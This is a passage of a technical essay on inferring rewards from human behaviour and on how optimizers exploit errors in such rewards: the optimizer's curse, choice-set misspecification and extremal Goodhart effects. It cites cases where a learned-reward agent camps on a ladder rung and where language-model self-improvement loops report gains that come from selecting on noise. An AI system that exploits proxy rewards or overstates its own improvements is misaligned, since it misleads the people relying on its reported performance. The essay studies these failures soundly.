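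From the rewards that make the observed policy optimal, Ng and Russell picked the one that separates it most clearly from the alternatives. Komanduru and Honorio require every declined action to be worse by a fixed margin, then choose the smallest reward that meets this requirement. They prove that with enough data the observed policy is optimal for the resulting reward. Both methods rule out the all-zero reward by assuming that people clearly dislike what they decline, although the choices are equally compatible with indifference.

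### A thousand refusals

Noisy rationality gives firmer conclusions, since a noisy person who was indifferent would take the option about half the time. Suppose people face the same two options 1,000 times and decline one of them every time. If $p$ is the chance of taking it on any one occasion, the chance of 1,000 refusals in a row is $(1-p)^{1000}$. This falls below 5% once $p$ exceeds 0.003, so with 95% confidence $p$ is at most about 0.003. In the Boltzmann model, the log of the odds between two options is $\beta$ times the difference in their returns, so

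$$\text{shortfall of the declined option}\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{0.997}{0.003}\approx\frac{5.8}{\beta}.$$

With $\beta=1$, the declined option is worth at least 5.8 units less than the alternative, which is a strong bound for an option nobody has ever taken. An optimizer using an inferred reward that satisfies this bound will avoid the option unless taking it has an expected gain elsewhere of more than 5.8 units. The bound grows slowly with more data, by 2.3 units for each tenfold increase in refusals.

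The calculation assumes that people considered the option on all 1,000 occasions. Suppose instead that they notice it only a fraction $q$ of the time, independently on each occasion, and choose between the two options only when they do. The chance of taking it is now $q$ times the chance of taking it once noticed, and the 1,000 refusals limit only the product:

| Share of occasions on which people notice the option | What 1,000 refusals imply, with $\beta=1$ |
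|---|---|
| 100% | at least 5.8 units worse |
| 10% | at least 3.5 units worse |
| 1% | at least 0.9 units worse |
| 0.6% | no better than the alternative |
| 0.299% or less | nothing |

In the last row, people could take the option every time they noticed it and the records would still look like this. The option might even be the best possible outcome for them. A longer record wouldn't necessarily help, because the fraction of people who notice could be smaller still. The occasions are also unlikely to be independent. If one courier makes 1,000 trips without knowing that a shortcut exists, none of those trips is evidence about the shortcut's value, even if the company records each one as a refusal.

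Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) study this mistake in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their opening example, a shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper pack with more peanuts beside it concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

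They then simulated people and robots on small grids where crossing lava is penalized and reaching a goal is worth 2. In one test, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, all of which crossed some lava. The robot assumed that the person had also considered, and rejected, a route that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. Because of this wrong assumption, the robot's true return was 0.666 lower than that of a robot that knew which routes the person had considered.

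With randomly drawn sets of options, the median loss was zero, so the mistake often made no difference to what the robot did. When the person had the best option and the robot only imagined too many alternatives, the mistake even helped slightly on average. The losses were worst when the person lacked the best option and each set contained options missing from the other, averaging 2.06 and reaching 24.7. In the worst of these cases, the person picked the better of two bad routes, which was the worst route on the robot's list. The robot concluded that the person wanted long walks through lava, the opposite of the truth. These are toy grids with artificial people, so the frequencies mean little, but the same reversal could happen wherever people have only poor options to choose from.

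### When a refusal counts as evidence

A refusal is informative only if the person could have taken the option, knew about it and had a fair idea of what it would lead to. The choice model must also correctly describe how the person's values lead to their actions. If someone avoids a train because they wrongly believe it is slow, their choice is evidence of that belief rather than of how much they enjoy trains.

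The tunnel plausibly meets all of these conditions. The mopeds fail the first one, because a bicycle can't reach 60 km/h and so the records contain no refusals at that speed.

A more capable optimizer can reach states that people could not, or consider plans that they never thought of. People had no chance to refuse these options, so the argument from avoidance is weakest where the optimizer could improve most on what people did.

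If people chose perfectly rationally among all the options they knew of and could reach, none of those options would be better than what they already do. Any real improvement would have to come from options they didn't know of or couldn't reach. An analyst who wants the optimizer to do much better than people is therefore relying on it to pick options of this kind, and people's failure to choose such an option is not evidence that it is worse.

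When people choose noisily, an optimizer can safely do a little better than they do. With $\beta=1$ and two options that differ by 1 unit, people lose about 0.27 units per choice on average because they sometimes pick the worse option. An optimizer can recover that loss by always picking the better one, without trying anything people haven't already chosen. Gains of this kind are well supported by evidence, but they can't exceed what people lose through their mistakes.

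### An expert who never visits the learner's options

An optimizer can face options the expert never chose simply because it starts from a different place. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020), a set of small diagnostic tests for methods that learn from people, includes a task called InitShift. The task is a tree with two levels of left-or-right choices and four leaves, worth +1, −1, −1 and +2 from left to right. The expert starts at the root and always goes right twice, to the leaf worth +2. The learner starts one step down the left branch, where it can reach only the first two leaves.

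The rationality inequalities imply, given the expert's path, that neither of those leaves is worth more than 2. The true values, +1 and −1, satisfy this, but so would −1 and +1. The learner has to choose between two leaves that the expert's behavior does not rank, so an inferred reward could predict all of the expert's moves and still lead the learner to the wrong leaf.

All the methods that Freire and colleagues trained on demonstrations failed this task. Those that learned a reward for each combination of state and action did worse than chance. The expert had always gone right, so these methods tended to reward going right, which from the learner's starting point leads to the leaf worth −1. Methods that learned a reward for states alone did about as well as chance. The one method that succeeded learned from comparisons between the learner's own paths, which included the two leaves in question.

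Freire and colleagues built the task to expose this weakness, so the failures are no surprise. Several methods did worse than chance, which is more worrying because it means they filled in the missing information with a pattern from the expert's behavior that happened to be wrong. Part of the problem is also that the expert was perfect. A Boltzmann-rational expert with $\beta=1$ would have gone left at the root 27% of the time, and on 88% of those trips would have picked the better of the two leaves. A few dozen such trips would be enough to rank the two leaves.

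### Behavior that fits opposite rewards

Even when people pass up an option they could reach, knew about and understood, an analyst can learn about their reward from this only by using a model of how they choose. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens when the analyst does not assume such a model. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The analyst sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward and the planner from it.

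Without restrictions, a policy cannot reveal the reward behind it. For any policy and any reward, some planner maps that reward to that policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial. Their paper's main contribution is to show that preferring simpler explanations, which is how scientists often escape such problems, does not help here.

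They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Running the planner on the reward produces the person's policy, so no pair that explains the person can be much simpler than that policy. But adding very little to the policy is enough to build a degenerate pair. One such pair describes a person who wants nothing and just happens to behave this way, and another describes a person who gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they do. These degenerate pairs are therefore close to the simplest possible.

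A third kind of explanation matters more for avoided states. It takes a sensible account of the person, negates the reward, and has the planner pursue the negative of whatever reward it receives. The two changes cancel, so the behavior is the same and the description is barely longer. On this account, couriers strongly want to ride through the tunnel against the traffic but reliably do the opposite of what they want, so their refusals become evidence that they place a high value on the ride rather than a low one.

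Nobody believes this about couriers, but their behavior gives no grounds for rejecting it. Both accounts predict every choice perfectly in every environment, so no held-out test could separate them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people judging each other's motives must rely on "normative assumptions", which are shared assumptions about what counts as roughly rational.

The result depends on a reasonable programming language, since some languages could make any chosen explanation the shortest. The further claim that sensible accounts of a person are more complex than degenerate ones is a conjecture supported by informal arguments. No working method considers every conceivable planner. Assuming perfect or noisy rationality, for example, rules out the perverse courier. In practice, the danger is more likely to come from a choice model that is roughly right.

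### A choice model that is slightly wrong

Suppose someone takes 3 units of reward now instead of a training course that would pay off 20 steps later. If the analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.95 per step, they will infer that the payoff is worth at most $3/0.95^{20}\approx 8.4$. If the person's true discount factor is 0.9, the upper limit is $3/0.9^{20}\approx 24.7$. An optimizer that uses the lower limit may pass up a payoff worth nearly three times as much.

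Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that even tiny errors of this kind can be serious. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. If the analyst's discount factor is wrong by any amount, the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one. The same holds for any error in the transition probabilities. Both results apply to models of behavior based on perfect rationality, Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy.

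Potential shaping explains the result for the discount factor. Suppose the person discounts by $\gamma_2$ and the analyst uses $\gamma_1$. Shaping payments based on $\gamma_2$ do not affect the person's behavior, so the analyst cannot tell whether they are part of the true reward. But they can be rewritten as

$$\gamma_2\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)=\big[\gamma_1\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)\big]+(\gamma_2-\gamma_1)\,\Phi(s').$$

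For an optimizer that discounts by $\gamma_1$, the part in square brackets cancels along a trajectory as usual, but the last term remains and acts as an ordinary reward for entering $s'$. With discount factors of 0.96 and 0.95 and a state where $\Phi=1{,}000$, this term adds 10 on every arrival. Another person with $\Phi=-1{,}000$ would behave identically, but for them the term subtracts 10 on every arrival, so no single inferred reward can be close to both people's rewards.

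This is a contrived worst case. An effect of 10 requires the person's true rewards to contain terms near 1,000 that almost cancel, which would be an odd preference. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidate rewards may avoid some of these results, provided the true reward remains among the candidates.

They also prove that almost identical policies can come from almost opposite rewards, for any choice model in which behavior changes smoothly with the reward. Someone with $\beta=1$ who prefers tea to coffee by 0.01 units picks tea 50.25% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference picks tea 49.75% of the time. Telling the two apart with 95% reliability takes over 100,000 choices, and a slight habit of reaching for the nearer cup would be enough to reverse the conclusion. The mistake hardly matters here, because the wrong drink costs either person only 0.01 units. The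 theorem does not account for the size of the stakes, so it is less alarming for choices that people care about a lot.

A wrong value of $\beta$ does not cause this problem, because it changes only the scale of the inferred reward. If $\beta$ were 2, the 5.8 units from 1,000 refusals would become 2.9, but every other difference inferred with the same $\beta$ would also halve.

### A perfect fit with the worst possible optimum

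A wrong choice model might fit the data poorly in these examples, but it does not always do so. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives a counterexample. Its data are people's choices between pairs of short trajectories, not demonstrations, but the lesson about fit applies to demonstrations too.

The example has three states, which we can picture as a traveler being at home (reward 0), in an airport queue (−1) or on a beach (21, say). Each attempt to leave home succeeds with probability 0.1. From the queue, the traveler can go to the beach or stay in the queue, and the beach always leads back home. The best plan is to keep traveling. A round trip takes 12 steps on average, with ten at home, one in the queue and one on the beach, and earns a total reward of 20, or 1.67 per step.

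Now show people two possible moves from the same place and ask which they prefer. They look ahead, so they prefer to end up in the queue rather than at home, because the queue leads to the beach. The probability that they choose the move ending in $s_1$ over the one ending in $s_1'$ depends on the values of those two states, where a state's value includes everything that can follow from it. The standard learning method assumes that people count only the rewards inside the short trajectory:

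$$\underbrace{\sigma\big(V(s_1)-V(s_1')\big)}_{\text{how people choose}}\qquad\qquad\underbrace{\sigma\big(\hat R(s_1)-\hat R(s_1')\big)}_{\text{how the method assumes they choose}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns a difference into a probability. The two expressions agree exactly when $\hat R$ equals $V$ plus a constant. Marklund and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, only such a reward minimizes the method's loss. This reward predicts people's choices as well as any model could.

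The inferred reward, relative to home, is 16.7 for the queue and 19.3 for the beach. A round trip therefore earns 36 over 12 steps, or 3 per step, while standing in the queue earns 16.7 per step. The optimizer keeps the traveler in the queue forever, which yields a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest average any policy in this environment can produce.

This happens because the inferred reward for the queue, relative to home, is 17.7 too high, an error that a perfect fit to people's choices did not reveal. Missing data did not contribute, since the comparisons cover all three states and the optimizer visits the queue only 12 times as often as a traveler following the best plan.

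Inverse reinforcement learning from demonstrations usually avoids this mistake because its choice models already include the return that follows each choice. The mistake can recur if the analyst assumes that people plan less far ahead than they do. For example, if the analyst models a traveler as thinking only one step ahead, the inferred reward would have to include a liking for queues to account for the queueing.

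It is less clear how common the problem is outside the example. Marklund and colleagues show that in their three states, mixing even a little value into the reward is enough to cause it if the beach is very rewarding and hard to get back to, but they leave a general theorem to future work. They also point to an earlier experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to climb a ladder to get a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

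People pass quickly through the ladder and the queue on the way to something better, but an optimizer can stay there indefinitely. An analyst can look for such states by comparing how long people and the optimal policy remain in each state after entering it.

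## Correcting the predicted reward for selection

An inferred reward can overstate the value of the optimum even if it does not overstate values on average. Suppose the delivery company compares three new routes that are, unknown to it, exactly as good as the current one. Its estimate of each route's value is unbiased, meaning that the estimates would average out to the true value if the company repeated the estimation many times with new data. In any one round, some estimates are too high and others too low. The company picks the route with the highest estimate, which is usually one it has overestimated, so it expects a gain that does not occur.

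Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They built on a 1984 article by Harrison and March, who called the difference between a decision's actual and expected results "postdecision surprise".

The proof takes two lines. Let $v_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $\hat v_i$ its unbiased estimate. Call the option with the highest estimate $k$ and the truly best option $m$. Then

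$$\hat v_k-v_k\;\ge\;\hat v_k-v_m\;\ge\;\hat v_m-v_m,$$

$$\text{so}\quad\mathbb{E}[\hat v_k-v_k]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}[\hat v_m-v_m]=0.$$

The first inequality holds because $m$ is truly at least as good as $k$, and the second because $k$ has at least as high an estimate as $m$. The estimates do not affect which option is truly best, so the error for $m$ averages zero. The chosen option is overestimated on average whenever another option has some chance of a higher estimate than $m$.

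### How large the overestimation gets

Suppose that all the options are equally good and that the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation (hereafter "noise") of 1. With three options, the expected overestimation is 0.85. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces Smith and Winkler's figures, which rise to 1.54 for ten options. A textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives about 2.0 for 30. The same calculation gives 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million. The growth is slow because the expected maximum of $N$ such errors never exceeds $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, a standard result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to analyze selection among a language model's answers.

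An optimizer can search over an enormous number of policies, but many of them share the same reward estimates. Suppose every policy visits ten states equally often, and each state has five equally good actions whose estimates have noise with a standard deviation of 1. There are $5^{10}$ policies, nearly ten million. The optimizer can find the policy with the highest predicted reward by taking the highest of five estimates in each state, so it overestimates the average reward per step by 1.16, the same as for a single choice among five options. Adding more states would multiply the number of policies without changing this overestimate. Four times as many observations would halve the noise and therefore the overestimate.

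Errors that all options share do not contribute to the curse. If the company overestimates demand by the same amount on every route, all its forecasts are too high, but the error does not change which route it picks.

Equally good options are the worst case. Smith and Winkler also considered three options with true values of $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$. The further apart the values are, the more often the highest estimate belongs to the truly best option, and the smaller the overestimation becomes. The numbers they first printed for this case were wrong, because of an error in their simulation. In a correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) gave larger values:

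| Gap between neighboring options ($\Delta$) | Overestimation as first printed | Corrected overestimation | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The wrong column still circulates, including in Ben-Haim's notes. It makes the curse seem to vanish once the options differ by about twice the noise, but a fifth of a unit remains.

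Overestimation can occur without regret. If the three routes are equally good, the company loses nothing by picking any of them, even though its forecast is 0.85 too high. A statistician who co-wrote a similar paper in 2007 stresses in a blog post also titled *The optimizer's curse* that the problem is an over-optimistic forecast, not a bad decision. But the forecast matters to someone deciding whether to approve an optimization. If switching routes reduces reward by 0.5 and the predicted gain is 0.85, the company will switch and lose 0.5 with no gain to offset it.

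### Shrinking each estimate toward a prior mean

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with what the analyst believed beforehand. Suppose that before seeing any estimates, the analyst expects the options' true values to follow a normal distribution with mean $m_0$ and standard deviation $\tau$. This is the prior. If the estimate $\hat v$ has normally distributed errors with noise $\sigma$, the expected true value given the estimate is

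$$\mathbb{E}[v\mid\hat v]=m_0+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\hat v-m_0).$$

This is the posterior mean. The fraction lies between 0 and 1, so the formula moves every estimate toward the prior mean, and moves noisy estimates further.

Posterior means are not subject to the curse if the prior and the noise model are right. Each one is the average true value given all the estimates. The analyst picks an option using those same estimates, so the choice adds no information and the expected surprise is zero. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) quotes the statistician Philip Dawid's version of this argument, that a posterior is the same whether the analyst chose the quantity in advance or after seeing the data.

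When all the estimates have the same noise and the same prior, the formula shrinks them by the same factor, which lowers the predicted reward but doesn't change the ranking. With unequal noise, the ranking can reverse. Under a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, an estimate of 3 with noise 0.5 shrinks to 2.4 (80% of its value), while an estimate of 4 with noise 2 shrinks to 0.8 (20%). An optimizer that used the raw estimates would pick the second option and expect a reward of 4.

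A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates the reversal with boxes of coins. One box holds 50 coins and is marked 50. Nine others hold 45 coins each, but each mark is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, so they read 53, 52, 37, 60, 44, 36, 56, 45 and 54. Someone who picks the box with the highest mark, 60, gets 45 coins, 5 fewer than the accurately marked box holds.

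Someone who knew only the marks and how the dice worked could have avoided this mistake. The nine marks average 48.6 and have a variance of 71.5, and the dice alone produce a variance of 66.5. Real differences between the boxes therefore account for about 5, so each mark should keep only 7% of its distance from the average. This correction lowers the 60 to 49.4, slightly less than the certain 50. The corrected figure is still 4.4 too high because the nine errors happened to be positive on average.

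For an inferred reward, the noisy boxes are the states that people rarely visited. If one observation of a state has a noise of 5, a hundred observations reduce it to 0.5 and six reduce it to about 2, which are the two cases above. With no observations, the noise is effectively infinite and the formula returns the prior mean. A reward model usually still outputs a definite number for such a state, with nothing to mark it as a guess. Unless the analyst also estimates the noise for each state, the correction treats a value based on a thousand visits the same as one based on none.

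### How much of the gain is real

Shrinkage also gives the true value that an optimizer should expect from a longer search. Suppose that the options' true values have a standard deviation of 1 and every estimate has a noise of 1, so that half of each estimate's distance from the prior mean is real:

| Number of options | Estimate of the chosen option | Its true value on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
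| 30 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

The overestimation keeps growing, but so does the true value. In their 2018 classification of how proxies fail under optimization, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant call this overestimation regressional Goodhart. Choosing by a noisy proxy selects partly for noise, so the true value falls short of the proxy. On its own, with noise of this kind, the effect is a reason to discount the forecast but not to stop searching. Extremal Goodhart, where the relation between proxy and true value breaks down at extreme values, is more dangerous.

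The correction works reasonably well when analysts can estimate a prior from many similar past cases. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 167 experiments that Meta had run twice. Shrinking all the first estimates toward a common mean reduced their average error by 12%, and a version that lets the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments reduced it by 21%. These gains are useful but modest, and the setting was unusually favorable. A company that runs hundreds of comparable experiments knows roughly how large their effects tend to be, but no such record exists for policies that no one has tried.

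Mudd and colleagues also describe when a good prior is not enough. The posterior means need no further adjustment if a company tests many different product changes and launches the promising ones, but they do if it tests the same change repeatedly and keeps only the experiments that look good. An analyst who reran the reward inference on new samples until one run predicted a large gain, and reported only that run, would be making the second kind of selection.

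### A fresh evaluation of the chosen option

Without a prior, an analyst can still remove the bias by evaluating the chosen option again with new data. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a short proof. The errors in the new estimate are independent of the errors that led to the choice, so they average zero whichever option the analyst chose. For the three equally good routes, the first estimate of the chosen route is 0.85 too high on average, while the second is right on average. The drawback is that any observations kept for the second estimate cannot help with the choice.

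Held-out demonstrations can test predictions only for the options they contain, so held-out bicycle trips cannot check the line's prediction for the mopeds. If the company fitted a second line to those trips and used it to value the mopeds, that line would also predict about 46.8, because it would be wrong for the same reason as the first. Splitting the data removes the effect of random errors, which differ between the halves, but not the effect of errors that both halves produce.

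Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, prove that this can happen even when the data cover every option. In their example, restated in terms of drug doses, the benefit rises steadily up to 99% of the maximum dose and then drops to zero at the maximum. An analyst has unlimited data, with all doses equally common, and fits a straight line through zero. Benefits range from 0 to 1, and the line's mean squared error is 0.003. The line predicts a benefit of 0.995 at the maximum dose, so an optimizer prescribes that dose, and the patients get no benefit. Another sample of any size would give the same line. In this example, at least, the analyst could catch the mistake by looking directly at the outcomes of patients who took nearly the maximum dose, because the data include them and they did badly.

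Inverse probability weighting evaluates a new policy using the outcomes of people who happened to do what that policy recommends. The analyst multiplies each recorded outcome by the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action, divided by the probability that the old policy took it. If the old policy took an action 5% of the time and the new one always takes it, each record of that action counts 20 times and the other 95% of records get zero weight. The estimate is unbiased if the analyst knows the old probabilities, the old policy sometimes took each action that the new one takes, and the new policy was chosen without using the data.

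Demonstrations alone are not enough for a fresh evaluation of the optimum. The optimum may include actions that people never took, so there is no data on them to reweight. Demonstrations also don't record how much people valued the results, so even where the actions overlap, an analyst has no values to average. A fresh evaluation therefore requires new evidence about the optimizer's behavior, such as people's ratings of it.

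### How often published studies skip this step

To find out how common the mistake is, Bastani and colleagues surveyed *Management Science*, a leading journal in the field. A keyword search for 2015 to 2024 returned 875 papers. They used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts for work that estimates a model from data, uses it to optimize a decision and reports the resulting improvement. They then read the 111 remaining candidates in full and confirmed that 55 met these criteria. Of these, 53 relied on a predictive model to calculate how much their new policy would help.

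Of the 53 papers, 35 evaluated the policy with the same model that the optimizer had used to find it. The most common defense, given in 25 papers, was that the model predicts accurately. Eleven papers (21%) set aside data to test the prediction model but never used those data to test the chosen policy, and reported the improvement that the model predicted. This is similar to approving an optimization because the inferred reward predicts held-out demonstrations well.

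The survey covers one journal, and the screening favored papers that advertise an improvement, so 53 out of 55 is not an estimate for research in general. The survey shows that the methods in those 53 papers could not have revealed a false gain, but it does not show that the reported gains are false.

A simulation in the same paper shows how large a false gain can be. Bastani and colleagues built an artificial dataset on the placement of refugees in cities, closely modeled on a real program, in which no placement policy could raise employment above the level achieved by random placement. The usual method still predicted a gain of around 60%. Published studies of real placement data had predicted gains of 22% to 75%, so the size of those predictions was not evidence that the gains were real. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the teams behind the earlier studies re-estimated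 its gains without using a predictive model and found a real improvement.

An optimizer can also account for the later evaluation when it chooses a policy. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) scores each policy on its expected gain and its expected z-score, which is the gain divided by its standard error when the analyst tests the policy by inverse probability weighting. A policy very different from the old one puts large weights on a few records, so its standard error is large. The policy with the highest expected z-score stays close to the old one and makes a small improvement that the data can confirm. Increasing the expected gain beyond that policy's lowers the expected z-score, and the decision-maker chooses how much of one to give up for the other.

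This approach sensibly avoids predicting gains that no one can verify, but it requires recorded outcomes and an old policy that tried every action at least occasionally. For an inferred reward, the equivalent would be to prefer policies close enough to the demonstrations that people's behavior provides evidence about them, and to give up the larger gains that more distant policies might offer.

### Selecting again and again on the same data

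Optimizers usually propose a change, keep it if it scores better, and repeat. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies language models that improve their own instructions this way. In each round, the model writes four new versions of its current instructions, answers a small set of test questions with each, and keeps the best version if it beats the current one. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection.

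The final score exceeded true accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 selection questions, depending on the model and task, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. When the starting instructions were already good, the average reported gains with 16 questions were 12.5 and 14.1 points over the first four runs on each of two tasks. These gains came almost entirely from selecting on noise, since accuracy on the unused questions changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

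Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average upward bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still about as large as a typical gain, so 64 questions are not enough to tell whether a particular loop has improved at all.

Shrinkage did less well. Hu and Tang estimated the noise from the loops' own records and shrank each gain accordingly. This removed most of the overstatement on average, but it left errors from −8.5 to +5.8 points within individual settings, because part of the error was shared by all four versions, so comparing them could not reveal it. They also tried accepting a change only if its posterior mean was positive, with a prior taken from earlier pilot runs. Loops using this rule ended 2.1 points below loops that accepted any change with a higher score. The difference was not statistically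 significant overall, but it was on one task, grade-school math problems, where the prior came from a single pilot run.

The models were small and the tasks were short, and other acceptance rules might do better. But the conditions favored a Bayesian correction, because the researchers had pilot data on the same task and could test any new version of the instructions on questions like the ones that mattered. An analyst who shrinks the inferred reward of an unvisited state has neither advantage.

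### A prior and a noise model for places nobody has been

In regions the demonstrations never reached, the corrected forecast depends on assumptions that the demonstrations cannot test. A wide prior does not avoid this problem. As $\tau$ grows, the shrinkage disappears and the posterior means return to the raw estimates. That is correct if the true values vary enormously, since the highest estimate then nearly always belongs to the best option. But analysts tend to choose a wide prior because they don't know what to expect. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) warns that the Bayesian answer then often matches the answer obtained by taking the estimates at face value, which is generally considered invalid after selection.

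The noise model matters just as much. Suppose the prior still has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the noise has standard deviation 0.5 in 99% of estimates and 10 in the rest. An estimate of 3 then implies an expected true value of 2.3. An estimate of 6 implies only 0.06, because a true value near 6 is so improbable that the estimate almost certainly has the larger noise. An analyst who assumed a noise of 0.5 throughout would shrink the 6 to 4.8 and choose it over the 3. The errors of an inferred reward follow this mixed pattern when it is accurate in familiar states and occasionally far off elsewhere.

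When large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, a longer search can make the outcome worse. *Whether or Where?* (2026) simulated picking the highest-scoring of up to 512 candidates. With normally distributed errors, the true value of the pick never fell as the number of candidates grew. When large errors were much more common than in a normal distribution, the true value rose at first and then fell. In theory, it should also eventually fall when errors are only slightly more prone to extremes than normal ones, but it did not do so within 512 candidates. Good results from a trial search therefore do not show that a much longer search will also go well.

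The prior mean also needs justification. Many methods use regularization, which pulls poorly supported estimates toward zero, and Bastani and colleagues prove that an optimizer can exploit the resulting bias. For example, if every familiar option is worth −1 and an untried one is worth −10, pulling the estimate for the untried option to zero makes it look like the best available. Demonstrated behavior also does not determine where zero lies on the reward scale.

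Shrinking estimates toward the demonstrators' average is more cautious. If the delivery company treats 60 km/h as a speed it has no evidence about and shrinks that estimate all the way to the bicycle average, its forecast for the mopeds falls from 46.8 to 13.5. The best bicycle speed, 20 km/h, is worth 17.0, so the optimizer stays there. This avoids the disaster, although the moped forecast is still 33.5 too high. But the company would also shrink its estimate for 30 km/h to 13.5, and so miss a speed worth 20. Under this prior, no untried option can have a higher predicted reward than the best familiar one, so the optimizer never leaves the demonstrations. To improve on them, the company would need a reason to expect a particular untried speed to be better than average, and the bicycle records don't provide one even after correction for selection.

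## Checking whether the reward holds at extreme values

Correcting for the optimizer's curse lowers a forecast by an amount learned from ordinary options. This works only if the inferred and true rewards are related in the same way at the extremes, which may not hold. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 meters, needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his feet. A coach who extrapolated from ordinary players would have expected him to be excellent, even after making a large allowance for noise.

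Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) uses the term "extremal Goodhart effect" for this kind of breakdown at extreme values of a proxy. Here the proxy is the inferred reward and the goal is the true reward. Garrabrant first proposed the classification in 2017. Its other three types are regressional, which includes the optimizer's curse; causal, where acting on the proxy breaks its link to the goal; and adversarial, where someone with different aims exploits the proxy.

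### Two ways a relation can break down

An extremal effect can come from what Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. The analyst learns a simplified relation that is accurate enough in the observed range, but the optimizer moves to a region where what it leaves out matters. A typical case is a low-degree polynomial that fits well because the higher-order terms are small in the data. The straight line fitted to the couriers' speeds failed this way, because danger lowers the value of riding by 3 units at 20 km/h but by 80 units at 60 km/h.

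In a change of regime, by contrast, the relation itself changes beyond some boundary, so even an analyst who has learned it perfectly on one side will be wrong on the other. For example, an instrument may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limit. A reading at the limit then goes with more storm damage than one would expect from lower readings.

Better data can help with model insufficiency. The true relation is the same everywhere, so precise measurements in the familiar range may reveal it. Manheim and Garrabrant caution, however, that the exact form is often hard to detect from a limited range. The couriers' values depart from the straight line by about 0.2, so an analyst with finer measurements than that would see the curve. But if the city banned speeds above 25 km/h in its cycle lanes, the value of riding would drop suddenly at 25 km/h, and no record of rides at 10 to 20 km/h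 could reveal this, however precise.

### Selecting points from a disc

Garrabrant illustrated the effect with a proxy and a goal that are correlated but confined to a disc. Suppose that both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) with a correlation of 0.8, except that only points within a distance of 5 from the center exist. Without the boundary, the average goal at a proxy value of $u$ would be $0.8u$. With it, the goal can never exceed $\sqrt{25-u^2}$:

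| Proxy value | Goal predicted by the ordinary trend | Highest goal possible | Average goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 3.65 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |

(Garrabrant wrote the limit as $U^2+V^2<n$ and put the end point at a proxy value of $n$, but the condition puts it at $\sqrt{n}$. The radius of 5 corresponds to $n=25$.)

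The trend line reaches the boundary at a proxy value of 3.9, where it predicts a goal of 3.1. The average goal peaks at 2.7, slightly before that point, because the boundary has already removed some of the best outcomes. Beyond the peak, the average goal falls as the proxy value rises. At the highest proxy value, the goal is 0, the same as the average for a random draw.

Someone choosing among random draws would rarely notice the boundary's effect. The best of 1,000 draws typically has a proxy value of about 3.2, where the boundary makes almost no difference. Only about one draw in 14,000 exceeds 3.65, and fewer than one in 100 million exceed 4.5. But an optimizer that can compute the maximum directly doesn't depend on random draws and will choose 5.

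Without the boundary, this would be an ordinary case of the optimizer's curse. A higher proxy value would always be better on average, and multiplying it by 0.8 would give the right forecast. With the boundary, an analyst who estimated the shrinkage from 1,000 ordinary draws would still get a factor very close to 0.8. At a proxy value of 5, the corrected forecast would be 4.0, the highest available, but the actual result would be 0.

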